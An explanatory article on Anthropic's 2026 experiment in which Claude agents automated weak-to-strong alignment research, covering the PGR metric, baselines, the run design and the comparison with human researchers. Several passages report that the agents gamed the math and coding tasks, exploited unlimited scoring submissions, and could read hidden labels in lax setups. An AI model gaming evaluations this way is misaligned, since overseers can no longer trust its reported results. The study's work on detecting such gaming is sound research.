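# Anthropic's April 2026 automated alignment researcher experiment

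## Weak-to-strong supervision and the idea of automating alignment research, 2022 to early 2026

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments on its own, using tools and computing power that people give it. Alignment research aims to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, described an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days working as AARs on how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents scored 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two human researchers scored 0.23.

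The problem and the scale come from a 2023 OpenAI paper. The plan to hand alignment research over to AI goes back at least to 2022.

### Supervising work that people cannot check

The standard way of aligning a chatbot in the early 2020s was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare two replies to the same request. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply the raters will prefer, and then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This works well as long as the raters can tell a good reply from a bad one. OpenAI's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gave the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No rater could confidently tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

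Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, defined it in Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) as a portfolio of techniques for using AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks. For instance, one model might criticise another model's output so that the human judge has less to find alone. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike and two co-authors reported that a model's critical comments raised the number of flaws people found in summaries by 50% on average. In a conference talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described a critic model that OpenAI had trained to point out bugs in code. The critic caught more of the bugs that people had planted,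 but when human judges used it to decide whether a program was correct, their improvement fell within the error bars.

Another approach is to accept that the supervision will be flawed and test whether a capable model can still learn the right thing from it. Anthropic also calls this scalable oversight, a term it uses for the whole problem of aligning models smarter than people.

Researchers in 2023 could not experiment directly on supervising superhuman AI, because they had no superhuman model and would have lacked the correct answers to grade one. Burns and colleagues instead used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman AI. Because the experimenters had the correct answers, they could measure how much the large model gained from the small model's supervision.

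### The 2023 experiment

For each task, the OpenAI team did three training runs. In each run, they started with a pretrained model, which had only been trained to predict text, and finetuned it, that is, trained it further on examples of that task.

In the first run, the team finetuned a small model on ground-truth labels, the correct answers recorded in the dataset. This model, the weak teacher, then labeled a fresh set of examples, some of them incorrectly. In the second run, the team finetuned a much larger model, the strong student, on the teacher's labels alone. In the third, they finetuned another copy of the large model on ground-truth labels to find the ceiling, the score it could reach with perfect supervision.

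A student that learns something beyond its teacher should land between the teacher and the ceiling. The measure of success is the share of that distance it covers, the performance gap recovered (PGR). As Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) wrote it out in the conference version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with the terms shortened here:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

In a hypothetical example, the weak teacher answers 60% of test questions correctly, the ceiling model 85%, and the student 66%. The student has gained 6 points out of a possible 25, so its PGR is 6/25, or 0.24. A student that matched its teacher would score 0, and one that did worse would score below 0. A student with a PGR of 1 would have 85% accuracy, so it would still get 15% of the questions wrong. One extra point of accuracy adds 0.04 to the PGR when the gap between teacher and ceiling is 25 points,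 but would add 0.2 if the gap were 5 points.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to pretrain as the smallest. They tested three kinds of task: 22 language datasets, on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, converted into two-way choices; chess puzzles, in which the model names the best move; and reward modelling on OpenAI's ChatGPT data, in which the model predicts which reply human raters preferred.

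Students outperformed their teachers in almost every case. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 system, typically recovered about half of the gap. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% with teachers closer in size to the student, but for any given teacher it fell as the student got larger. On reward modelling, students usually recovered around 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

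That last figure is worrying because companies rely on reward modelling to align their chatbots. Leike said in his 2024 talk that he didn't care very much about the language tasks and wanted to see reward modelling work. If people one day supervise models more capable than themselves and the same result holds, RLHF would leave those models performing far below their abilities. He also pointed out that this is reasoning by analogy, since humans are different from small models. Anthropic's 2026 experiment used a task of this harder kind, judging which of two chat replies is better.

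The team also tried to improve on plain finetuning, but no method worked in every setting. For chess, they used a chain of models in which each model taught a slightly larger one. This raised the PGR on chess but gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling. An "auxiliary confidence loss", an extra term in the training objective that rewards the student for trusting its own answer, helped most on the language tasks. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it lifted the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, places a GPT-4 taught in this way by a GPT-2-level model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

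### Why a student can surpass its teacher

It isn't obvious that this should work, because the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's labels, including the mistakes. A student that reproduced them perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

Burns and colleagues' main explanation is that the strong model has mostly learned the task already. Pretraining on a vast amount of text has given it some representation of, say, whether a film review is favourable, so the weak labels only have to indicate which of its existing representations to use. One of the team's side experiments supports this. They used ground-truth labels to train linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on the original large model and 78% on the same model after it had been finetuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full finetuning on the ground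 truth. Finetuning on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations.

The teacher's mistakes are also hard to copy. Larger students agreed with their teacher's errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to memorise them. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, offers a Bayesian interpretation in which the labels are better evidence for the teacher's quirks than for the truth, but the student starts with a much stronger prior on the truth.

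Long training on the teacher's labels can override the student's prior and make the student less accurate. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the OpenAI team often saw the student's accuracy rise and then fall well before it had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the language tasks, but the team could find that moment only by looking at the ground truth. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical study, proves bounds on the student's error and reaches a similar conclusion, that the teacher has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated and the student should not train on its labels for too long. For regression, where the model predicts a quantity, the study also proves that under certain assumptions the student beats its teacher by at least the amount on which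 the two disagree.

In its simplest form, the confidence loss replaces the teacher's label with a weighted average of that label and the student's current answer, after rounding the student's answer to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Suppose, with invented figures, that the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, the student's answer rounds to "no", and the two have equal weight. The training target is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3, which is closer to the student's answer. The student's answer can therefore override the teacher's label when the teacher is uncertain.

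EleutherAI tested weak-to-strong supervision on other models by having a small model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, teach Llama 3 8B, and found positive PGR on all 21 datasets that left any room for improvement. The group then tried other loss functions, filtering out suspicious labels, and having the student relabel its own training data, but none of these helped consistently. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, which was too few to rule out chance. Anthropic's 2026 experiment also used a small Qwen model as the teacher, so its agents were working in a similar setup to one where several sensible ideas had already failed to help consistently.

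Burns and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses in the analogy with human supervision, both of which would make the results look too good. First, future models will have read enormous amounts of human writing and may be excellent at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones, so a human teacher's errors could be much easier to copy than a small model's. Second, people can do the test tasks and have written about them, so the student has probably seen something like the answers in pretraining, which would not be the case for superhuman knowledge. The team had a little evidence against the second concern, since an image model pretrained without category labels still did much better than its weak teacher, the 2012 classifier AlexNet.

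### The plan to automate alignment research

The weak-to-strong paper was part of a larger plan. On 29 March 2022, Leike had published an essay called "A minimal viable product for alignment" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike's equivalent was an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors, so that people would not have to solve the whole problem themselves.

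By August 2022 this was policy at OpenAI, whose statement of its approach listed three pillars: training AI with human feedback, training AI to assist human evaluation, and training AI to do alignment research. The third rests on the belief that judging alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, so people can move from doing the research to reviewing it. Leike and his co-authors also said the plan could fail because the least capable model useful for alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless it was aligned first.

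In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, with a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then and four years to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI. The team's first goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Leike told Filan that he pictured AI taking over one type of task at a time, rather than replacing one employee at a time, until it did 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. The share has to be that high because the work left to humans limits total output. A staff that still does half the tasks can only double its output, while one that does 1% of them can increase it about a hundredfold.

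Leike divided the tasks into two kinds. The first was ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing an experiment, running it and looking at the results. The second was deciding what to work on, for example which experiment would improve scalable oversight, or what to do after finishing a paper. He expected the AI industry to automate the first kind in any case, and saw automating the second as the alignment team's job.

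The weak-to-strong paper, the team's first, came out that December. It posed a research problem, and a good solution might also help train the automated researcher. Leike made this connection in his 2024 talk, after leaving OpenAI. "Is this good alignment research?" is a yes-or-no question for which nobody has reliable labels, so a strong model will have to learn to answer it from a weak supervisor. OpenAI's later, broader target is to build by March 2028 an automated AI researcher that can set its own research questions, as Fortune (2026) reported in September 2026.

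Leike's two buckets overlap with the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which has since become standard in this debate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, credits the distinction to Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, though hardly anyone can define what makes it a picture of a bus. The troublesome fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

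Alignment research involves more fuzzy tasks than research on making AI more capable. A capabilities researcher can train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. Carlsmith calls this kind of work "number-go-up" in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model would do something harmful once people rely on it, and has to infer that from indirect tests.

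Leike, now at Anthropic, returned to the plan in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), an essay subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". He wrote that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". Claude was by then writing almost all of his team's research code, running most routine experiments without help and reading most of the transcripts in which researchers look for bad behaviour. In an informal poll, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. He also wrote that current methods depended on people being able to read and understand what a model produces, and that aligning models beyond that point remained unsolved. His team had spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks, had made little progress, and did not really know why.

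His answer was that much alignment research could go ahead without them. Several areas already had a metric to improve, and PGR was his example for weak-to-strong supervision. Anthropic's experiment three months later took this approach. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, calls the problem "outcome-gradable", meaning that a program can score a proposed method from its results alone. This is possible only because the experimenters hold ground-truth labels that a real supervisor of superhuman AI would lack. The paper's five authors include Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper.

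For areas without such a number, Leike suggested writing a scoring guide and refining it until it was hard enough to hack. Reward hacking, or gaming the evaluation, means raising a score without solving the problem it is meant to measure. For example, using the true test labels to decide when to stop training a student would game a weak-to-strong test, because the PGR would rise without any progress on learning from weak labels alone.

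## The test Anthropic built and the human score

Jiaxin Wen, Liang Qiu, Joe Benton, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike ran the experiment, partly through the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds and mentors outside researchers working on AI safety. They kept the design of the 2023 study, with a weak teacher, a strong student and PGR as the score.

OpenAI's team mainly wanted to know what a student can learn from flawed labels. Wen and colleagues allowed a wider range of methods, including ones that ignore the teacher and draw directly on what the student learned in pretraining. They disqualified methods that found the answers without using either the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge.

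### Teacher and student

Both models belong to Qwen, a family of language models that the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has about half a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Alibaba had already finetuned it to hold conversations, which is why its name includes "Chat". The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has about four billion parameters and comes from a later generation. "Base" means that it had only gone through pretraining, so it may have learned a good deal about mathematics, for example, and still not respond to a question with an answer.

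Wen and colleagues give three reasons for choosing this pair. The two models differ substantially in performance, and without that gap PGR would have almost nothing to measure. The teacher does better than chance on the tasks, so its labels carry some information. Both models are also small enough for fast experiments, with each finetuning run taking less than two hours, which is important when agents work by trial and error. Anthropic adds that it uses models with downloadable weights for all its Fellows projects.

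Approaches that relied on reinforcement learning or in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) mostly failed on models this small, though the team thought they might work on more capable ones. This limited the human researchers as well as the agents, because some of the earlier methods they could draw on need these kinds of learning.

### Three yes-or-no tasks

Each of the three tasks requires a yes-or-no answer. In chat preference, the model sees a user's request and two replies and judges whether the first reply is better. In math verification, it judges whether a solution to a problem is correct. In coding verification, it judges whether a program solves a programming problem.

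A base model only continues text, so the experimenter has to phrase such a question as text to continue. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, used prompts that gave a problem, then a claim such as a worked solution, then the words "I think this Claim is". The model's answer was whichever of "True" and "False" it gave the higher probability as the next word. For chat replies, the claim was that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B.

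For the April test, the team gave each task two training splits, one for the teacher and one for the student, and two held-out test sets. The in-distribution set used new examples from the same source as the training data, while the out-of-distribution set used examples from another source or of another difficulty.

| Task | Training and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
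| Chat preference | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Math verification | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Coding verification | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, published by the chip company Nvidia, are collections of chatbot replies that human annotators rated or compared. RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 are benchmarks for reward models. DAPO-Math-17K is a large set of competition-style mathematics problems, and the AIME is an American contest for strong secondary-school students. TACO is a collection of programming problems sorted by difficulty.

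"Out-of-distribution" therefore means something different from task to task. The chat preference test examples come from datasets that other people built for another purpose, while the coding ones come from the same collection as the training data and differ only in being harder. If that collection has a quirk in how it was put together, a method that exploits it could do well on both coding tests.

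### Keeping the answers from the agents

Wen and colleagues removed every ground-truth label, for both the training and test data, from the agents' workspaces. An agent could see the problems and the teacher's judgements of them. To find out how well a method worked, it sent its predictions for the test examples to a remote server, which compared them with the correct answers and returned a PGR. The team set no limit on the number of submissions, and the agents later exploited this.

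How someone runs the published code determines whether the agent can read the ground-truth labels. According to SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the repository's documentation, the simplest local setup may let the agent read them, which would make its scores worthless. The stricter options put the agent in an isolated container or on a separate cloud machine.

Even when the labels are hidden, a model may be able to guess them from other features of the examples. If 80% of the programs for easy problems were correct and only 20% of those for hard ones, for instance, a model could score 80% by answering "True" to every easy problem and "False" to every hard one, without reading any code. To prevent this, the team balanced True and False labels at each difficulty level in the coding data. They also took the programs from a variety of language models, so that the dataset would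 not reflect one model's writing style. They report making sure that a model could not solve the tasks just by remembering its pretraining data.

Even so, the agents found several ways to solve the math and coding tasks without using the teacher or the student's knowledge. So the team had the agents optimize their scores on chat preference alone, which was harder to game, and kept math and coding to test whether methods found on chat would work on other tasks.

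It makes sense that chat preference would resist gaming better, because an agent with a computer can run a program to see whether it works but has no comparable way to find out which of two replies an annotator liked more. That also makes chat preference the closest of the three to the problem weak-to-strong research is supposed to help with, where there is no independent way to check the answer.

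### The methods the agents had to beat

The team ran five existing methods as baselines to compare with the agents' results. Four adapt techniques from earlier papers, and the fifth uses only prompting.

Training on weak labels is the plain method from 2023, in which the student finetunes on all of the teacher's labels, right and wrong.

Training on confident weak labels uses only the examples that the teacher labeled with fairly high confidence. If the teacher puts the probability that reply A is better at 0.96 for one pair and 0.54 for another, the student trains only on the first pair. The remaining labels should contain fewer errors, but there are fewer of them, and they probably come from the easier cases. EleutherAI had already found that filtering out suspicious labels did not help consistently.

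Zero-shot prompting involves no training, and the prompt contains no worked examples. The team gave the student each question with an optimised prompt that Anthropic has used to make its pretrained models behave like assistants. This method still gets a PGR, since the formula needs only the strong model's accuracy, and the result shows how much of the gap prompting alone can close. The result varied by task, and the student's zero-shot answers were much weaker on coding than on math. In the 2025 paper, Wen, Ankner and colleagues tried the same kind of prompt on Meta's Llama 3 models and found that it often did no better than random guessing on any of their three benchmarks.

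Unsupervised elicitation also does without the teacher, but it trains the student on labels that the student generates itself. The 2025 paper, whose authors also include Leike and Collin Burns, the first author of the 2023 weak-to-strong paper, describes one way to choose those labels. The method looks for a set of labels with the highest possible score:

U = α × P − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. For each example, the method shows the model all the other examples with their labels and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to this example's label. P is the sum of these logarithms. I counts the contradictions, such as calling reply A better than reply B and also B better than A, and α sets how much weight P gets relative to I.

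One of the paper's illustrations uses the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Labelling both true scores higher than labelling both false, because a pretrained model already has a concept of harmlessness that both claims fit. The method penalizes contradictions because a set in which every example has the same label is very predictable but useless. When the researchers removed the penalty, the search almost always produced such a set on chat preferences.

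In 2025, Llama 3 reached 68.0% accuracy on Alpaca, a chat preference dataset, after training on labels from the search, compared with 65.5% after training on one human label per example. The researchers also trained an assistant from the pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4, using a reward model trained only on labels from the search. On average, it performed as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding.

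The method can only bring out concepts that already stand out to the model. When the researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

The human researchers in the April test used a simpler version, which Wen and colleagues describe as "zero-shot-based". Presumably, the student was trained on its own answers to a prompt without examples. The repository also contains a version that puts labelled examples in the prompt, but SourcePulse reports that the team left it out of the main experiments because Qwen3-4B-Base was not good enough at learning from them. The 2025 search relies on that ability because it evaluates each label using the others. In preliminary tests for the 2025 paper, starting the search from zero-shot answers to every example often trapped it in a poor solution. The April baseline is therefore probably much weaker than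 the 2025 method.

Critic training tries to make the teacher a better judge. The student learns by reinforcement learning to write critiques that help the teacher assess an answer, for instance by pointing out that one step in a solution does not follow from the step before. OpenAI built critic models on the same idea to help human raters, but here the rater is a small model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a study of a related technique, notes that such critics can also make up problems. A teacher with half a billion parameters may have particular trouble telling real problems from invented ones.

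### Seven days of tuning

Two of the five authors spent seven days tuning the four methods from earlier papers on the chat preference task. Their best result was a PGR of 0.23, measured on held-out data that included both in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples. Anthropic compared this human score with the agents' 0.97. Because it comes from tuning existing methods, the human score doesn't show what two researchers could have invented in that week.

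The best of the four methods was probably the simplest, finetuning on the teacher's labels. One chart in Wen and colleagues' account describes the baseline as their implementation of the 2023 OpenAI method, and another describes it as the strongest human baseline. If both charts refer to the same result, then filtering the labels, unsupervised elicitation and critic training all failed to beat simple finetuning after a week's work.

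A score of 0.23 is about what one would expect from earlier work. Most of the baselines in the April test scored around 0.2. In OpenAI's 2023 study, the student models usually recovered less than that on reward modelling, the closest task, though the models and data were different. So the two researchers do not seem to have done unusually badly, and the test left plenty of room for a better method.

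It is harder to tell how large an improvement 0.23 is in everyday terms, because Wen and colleagues don't report the number of examples in each dataset or the accuracies of the teacher, student and ceiling model they used to calculate PGR. If the ceiling model was 30 percentage points more accurate than the teacher, the best human-tuned method gained about 7 points over the teacher, compared with about 3.5 if the difference was 15 points.

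The smaller figure is plausible for this kind of task, because people often disagree about which reply is better and even a model trained on human labels can be wrong fairly often. Llama 3, for example, reached 65.5% on Alpaca when trained on human labels. The researchers took the majority view of four annotators as the correct answer, so a model trained on single annotators' opinions still disagreed with the majority about a third of the time.

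Other researchers can work out the missing figures themselves, because the team published its datasets and code. Edge's *Sandbox for Automated Weak-to-Strong AI Alignment Research* (2026), a machine-written summary of the repository, lists an archive of precomputed baseline results among the files.

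## The five-day run of nine Claude instances

Before the main run, Wen and colleagues did many smaller development runs to find out how much to tell the agents. The agents generally did better with less instruction. The team calls this a consistent pattern but did not test it at full scale, and gives no scores for the development runs.

### Lessons from the development runs

In one design, every agent had to follow a fixed workflow: propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, do a quick test, run the full training, analyse the results and start again. Agents with this workflow did worse than agents with none. The workflow caused problems when an idea depended on an untested assumption, because it led agents through planning and into full training before they had checked the assumption. Without a workflow, agents tended to run a small experiment first and train a model only if the assumption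 held. For example, if a method works only when the student's internal activations already differ between good and bad replies, an agent can check that on a small sample before it spends up to two hours on finetuning.

This may not apply to all workflows. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up study from August, used a much more prescribed loop. In every round, the agent had to search the literature, rank a few candidate methods, write up its choice as a short paper and get the code approved before training. The agents still improved their scores on all ten problems they worked on. Each training run took only about 30 minutes, so skipping a small preliminary experiment mattered less than it would have in April. The August study did not compare its loop with having no workflow.

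Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance for the agents to use. The agents made much less progress with these than when they started from a vague direction and worked out the details themselves. One reason was that the pool contained too many versions of the same few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Having Claude generate more ideas, check them and debate them reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. The other reason was that many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. An agent committed to one of them kept using computing time on it after the first bad results, when it would otherwise have switched to something else.

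The team also considered whether evolutionary search or the agents themselves should choose the next idea. In evolutionary search, a program keeps a collection of ideas, scores each by its PGR and makes variations on them. It can keep the ideas diverse by giving extra weight to neglected directions, but it receives only the final score from each experiment. If a training run fails because the updates to the model became too large, the program may drop the whole direction, whereas Claude could read the training log, find the cause, change a setting and run the experiment again. The team concluded that it was better to let the agents choose, partly because their judgement should improve with each new model while the evolutionary program would stay the same.

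The team tried three ways for agents to learn from one another's findings: a database they could search by keyword, a remote search tool meant to allow deeper queries, and a full copy of all findings in each agent's workspace. The local copies worked best. Even with the more capable search tool, agents mostly typed in something like keywords, so they found only what they already knew to look for. With local copies, they could browse the files and sometimes came across a useful result by accident.

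Later studies suggest that sharing findings does help. Chen and colleagues had agents work on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with a shared forum and 17.1% without it, but each version was run only once, so the difference could be chance. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a system in which agents with different specialities can build on one another's trials. In a sequence of 91 trials on a model-training task, trials built on earlier ones 86 times, and in 76 of those cases the earlier trial came from an agent with a different speciality.

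### The main run

For the main run, Wen and colleagues used a dashboard to start nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 and watch their progress. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It could post findings to a shared forum, read the others' posts, and save or download code snapshots through a common storage system. The team kept the important logs outside the sandboxes so that an agent could not delete them by accident.

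The agents also had some background information on training and running models, ready-made functions for doing both, the code for the human-tuned baselines, and a tool for submitting predictions to the scoring server. They decided for themselves when to propose a hypothesis, analyse data, train a model or abandon an idea. This kind of work is called hill-climbing because the agents improve a method step by step, keeping the changes that raise its score.

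After five days, the best PGR on the chat preference task was 0.97. The agents had worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in Claude API use and model training, or $22 per agent-hour. Nine agents running nonstop for five days would have worked 1,080 hours, so each was active about three-quarters of the time on average. Some stopped well before the others.

A PGR of 0.97 would put the best method's accuracy within half a percentage point of the ceiling model's if the ceiling model was 15 points more accurate than the teacher, and within one point if it was 30 points more accurate.

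The $18,000 doesn't include the time researchers spent building the datasets, tuning the baselines, and looking for ways the agents had gamed the test. Another team automating work on a new problem would have to spend similar time before its agents could start.

### Runs with and without assigned directions

The run that reached 0.97 was the "directed" one, in which the researchers gave each agent a different starting point. Anthropic says, for example, that it encouraged one agent to use interpretability tools, which examine what goes on inside a model, and asked another to consider giving some training examples more weight than others. In issue 454 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the team's description of the directions as "very ambiguous and short". The team's example is combining weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation.

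For comparison, the team ran nine more agents without assigned directions. These agents improved more slowly and finished with a lower PGR. Anthropic describes it as almost triple the human score of 0.23, which puts it somewhere below 0.69.

Wen and colleagues thought the undirected agents had done worse because they all had similar ideas. To measure this, they had Claude sort every proposed idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as self-training, data filtering, changes to the loss function, and ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. At each step they then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families that the agents were working on:

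H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of active agents whose current idea belongs to family i, and the entropy is in bits. If all nine agents are working on self-training, that family has a share of 1 and the entropy is 0 bits. If every agent is working on a different family, each share is 1/9 and the entropy is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. With five agents on self-training, two on data filtering and two on ensembles, the entropy is about 1.44 bits.

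Converting the entropy H from bits into an effective number of families, 2 to the power of H, can make it easier to picture. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* uses an equivalent conversion for its own agents' ideas. In the last example, the effective number is about 2.7, slightly less than the three families in use, because more than half the agents are in one family.

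The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few families, including self-training, and their entropy fell quickly, which the team calls entropy collapse. The directed agents stayed more spread out. Nine copies of one model with the same instructions would plausibly start with similar ideas, and the shared forum may have increased the concentration, since an early success by one agent gives the others a reason to copy it.

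The entropy measure is coarse because the families are broad, so two agents working on loss functions could be trying quite different things. The highest possible entropy also falls as agents finish, to about 2.32 bits when five are left, and the researchers left out the points with fewer than five. A more serious problem is that the comparison has only one team of nine agents in each condition. The error bands on the entropy chart come from resampling the agents within each team, but those agents were reading one another's findings, and resampling them doesn't show how much a second undirected team would have differed from the first.

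The August study makes it doubtful that diversity always matters this much. In it, Chen and colleagues used the same kind of entropy measure and found no correlation between the breadth of the agents' ideas and their progress. Diversity stayed roughly flat, declining slightly, while scores kept rising. The 30 runs given a starting idea written by an experienced human researcher reached scores similar to those of 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

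These results don't quite contradict April's. The human ideas in August were specific proposals that the agents had to implement faithfully before trying anything else, whereas April's directions were only a few words long. The August agents also began by surveying the literature, which may have partly served the same purpose as April's directions. On a well-studied problem, it may do little harm if every agent settles on the method already favoured in the literature.

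The amount of guidance that helps also seems to depend on the task. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested agents at Meta on creating benchmarks for other AI agents. The goal was to write valid tasks that are hard for current models. With no human direction, the agent's benchmark was so easy that the main test model scored 90 out of 100. When the agent was told in one sentence to test whether a model can judge authors' replies to peer reviewers, the score was still 84.4. With a detailed specification, it was 43.5. The effect of the instructions alone is uncertain, because the detailed version also came with source material chosen by a person, and the score of 90 comes from a single run in which the agent picked its own topic.

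A plausible reason for the difference is that in April, an agent with a vague direction could try something and get a score that measured exactly what the researchers had asked it to improve. By contrast, a low score on a new benchmark might mean that the tasks are hard, broken or impossible. An agent that has to tell these apart may need more detail about what the person wants.

Clark points out that humans supplied some of the diversity in the April experiment by writing the agents' directions, and calls this the only meaningful role a human played. That seems to understate the human role, since people also chose the problem, built the test and wrote the baselines. On the other hand, agents given no directions still covered roughly 0.45 of the 0.74-point gap between the human score and 0.97. The researchers also do not seem to have steered the agents towards answers they already had, because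 they report that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. A useful further test would be to have Claude write the vague directions itself.

### Did the methods just get more complicated?

An agent that works for days to improve one score might keep adding tricks until its method has twenty parts, each of which helps slightly on that particular dataset. Such a method would be hard to reproduce and probably wouldn't work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues tracked complexity using Claude's rating of the code, the number of lines of code, and the number of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) needed to describe the method.

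Complexity and PGR rose together early in the runs, but later PGR kept rising while complexity hardly changed. The team says the measures may overstate complexity, since some parts of a method may do nothing, but that the agents usually removed such parts themselves. They found them with ablation studies, which involve removing one component at a time to see whether the score drops.

In August, Chen and colleagues found instead that methods grew more complex over the course of a run for every problem. More complex methods also had higher scores overall, but mainly because both complexity and scores rose over time. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the relationship was weaker or even reversed. Both studies therefore suggest that agents were not raising their scores simply by adding parts. This doesn't rule out overfitting, because even a short method can depend on a peculiarity of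 one dataset.

### Did Claude beat the human researchers?

Wen and colleagues write that their agents "outperform human researchers", and The Decoder made the same claim in its headline, *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The article also reports that the method failed to help Claude Sonnet 4 and that the agents tried to game the test. But it describes the human score only as what two researchers reached in seven days, and does not mention that they spent those days tuning existing methods.

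This omission is important because the agents could combine those methods, change them or invent new ones. Two researchers free to do the same might have scored well above 0.23, though the earlier attempts by OpenAI and EleutherAI suggest it would not have been easy. The comparison does support the claim that the agents found methods that beat carefully tuned versions of published ones, which is roughly what a machine-learning paper on a new method has to show.

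The agents also had a head start. They could read and run the humans' baseline code from the beginning, and Anthropic's chart of their progress starts from the human score at hour zero. It would be fair to say that the agents spent their five days continuing the humans' seven days of work. However, researchers normally build on earlier code too, and the head start accounts for at most the first 0.23 of the final score, so the agents still had to find the other 0.74.

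If the two researchers worked eight hours a day for seven days, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' 800. Even working around the clock, they could have put in only 336. The result is therefore little evidence of whether an hour of Claude's research is more productive than an hour of a person's, and nobody knows what the two researchers would have achieved with 800 hours.

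Money may be a fairer basis for comparison. Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers in their August study $150 an hour. At that rate, 112 hours would cost $16,800 before computing costs, close to the $18,000 that the agents cost. This rough estimate suggests that the two sides had similar budgets. The agents also had an advantage in calendar time, and a team with more money could run more of them in parallel, whereas finding and training more researchers would take much longer.

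The agents had no limit on submissions, and the final score of 0.97 is the best result out of everything they tried. Each finetuning run took under two hours, so the 800 agent-hours left room for at least 400 runs. The highest of many noisy measurements is usually partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues say that their own best scores, each the highest of about 150 methods, are biased upwards for this reason. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set in effect became a validation set, which is data that researchers use to choose between methods rather than to measure the chosen one.

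Suppose, as an invented example of this effect, that 150 methods are equally good and that the random error in each measured PGR has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The highest-scoring method would then appear about 0.13 better than it is. For luck alone to produce the whole difference of 0.74, the error would have to be more than five times as large. The other five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored between 0.62 and 0.93, so the result does not depend on one method's lucky score.

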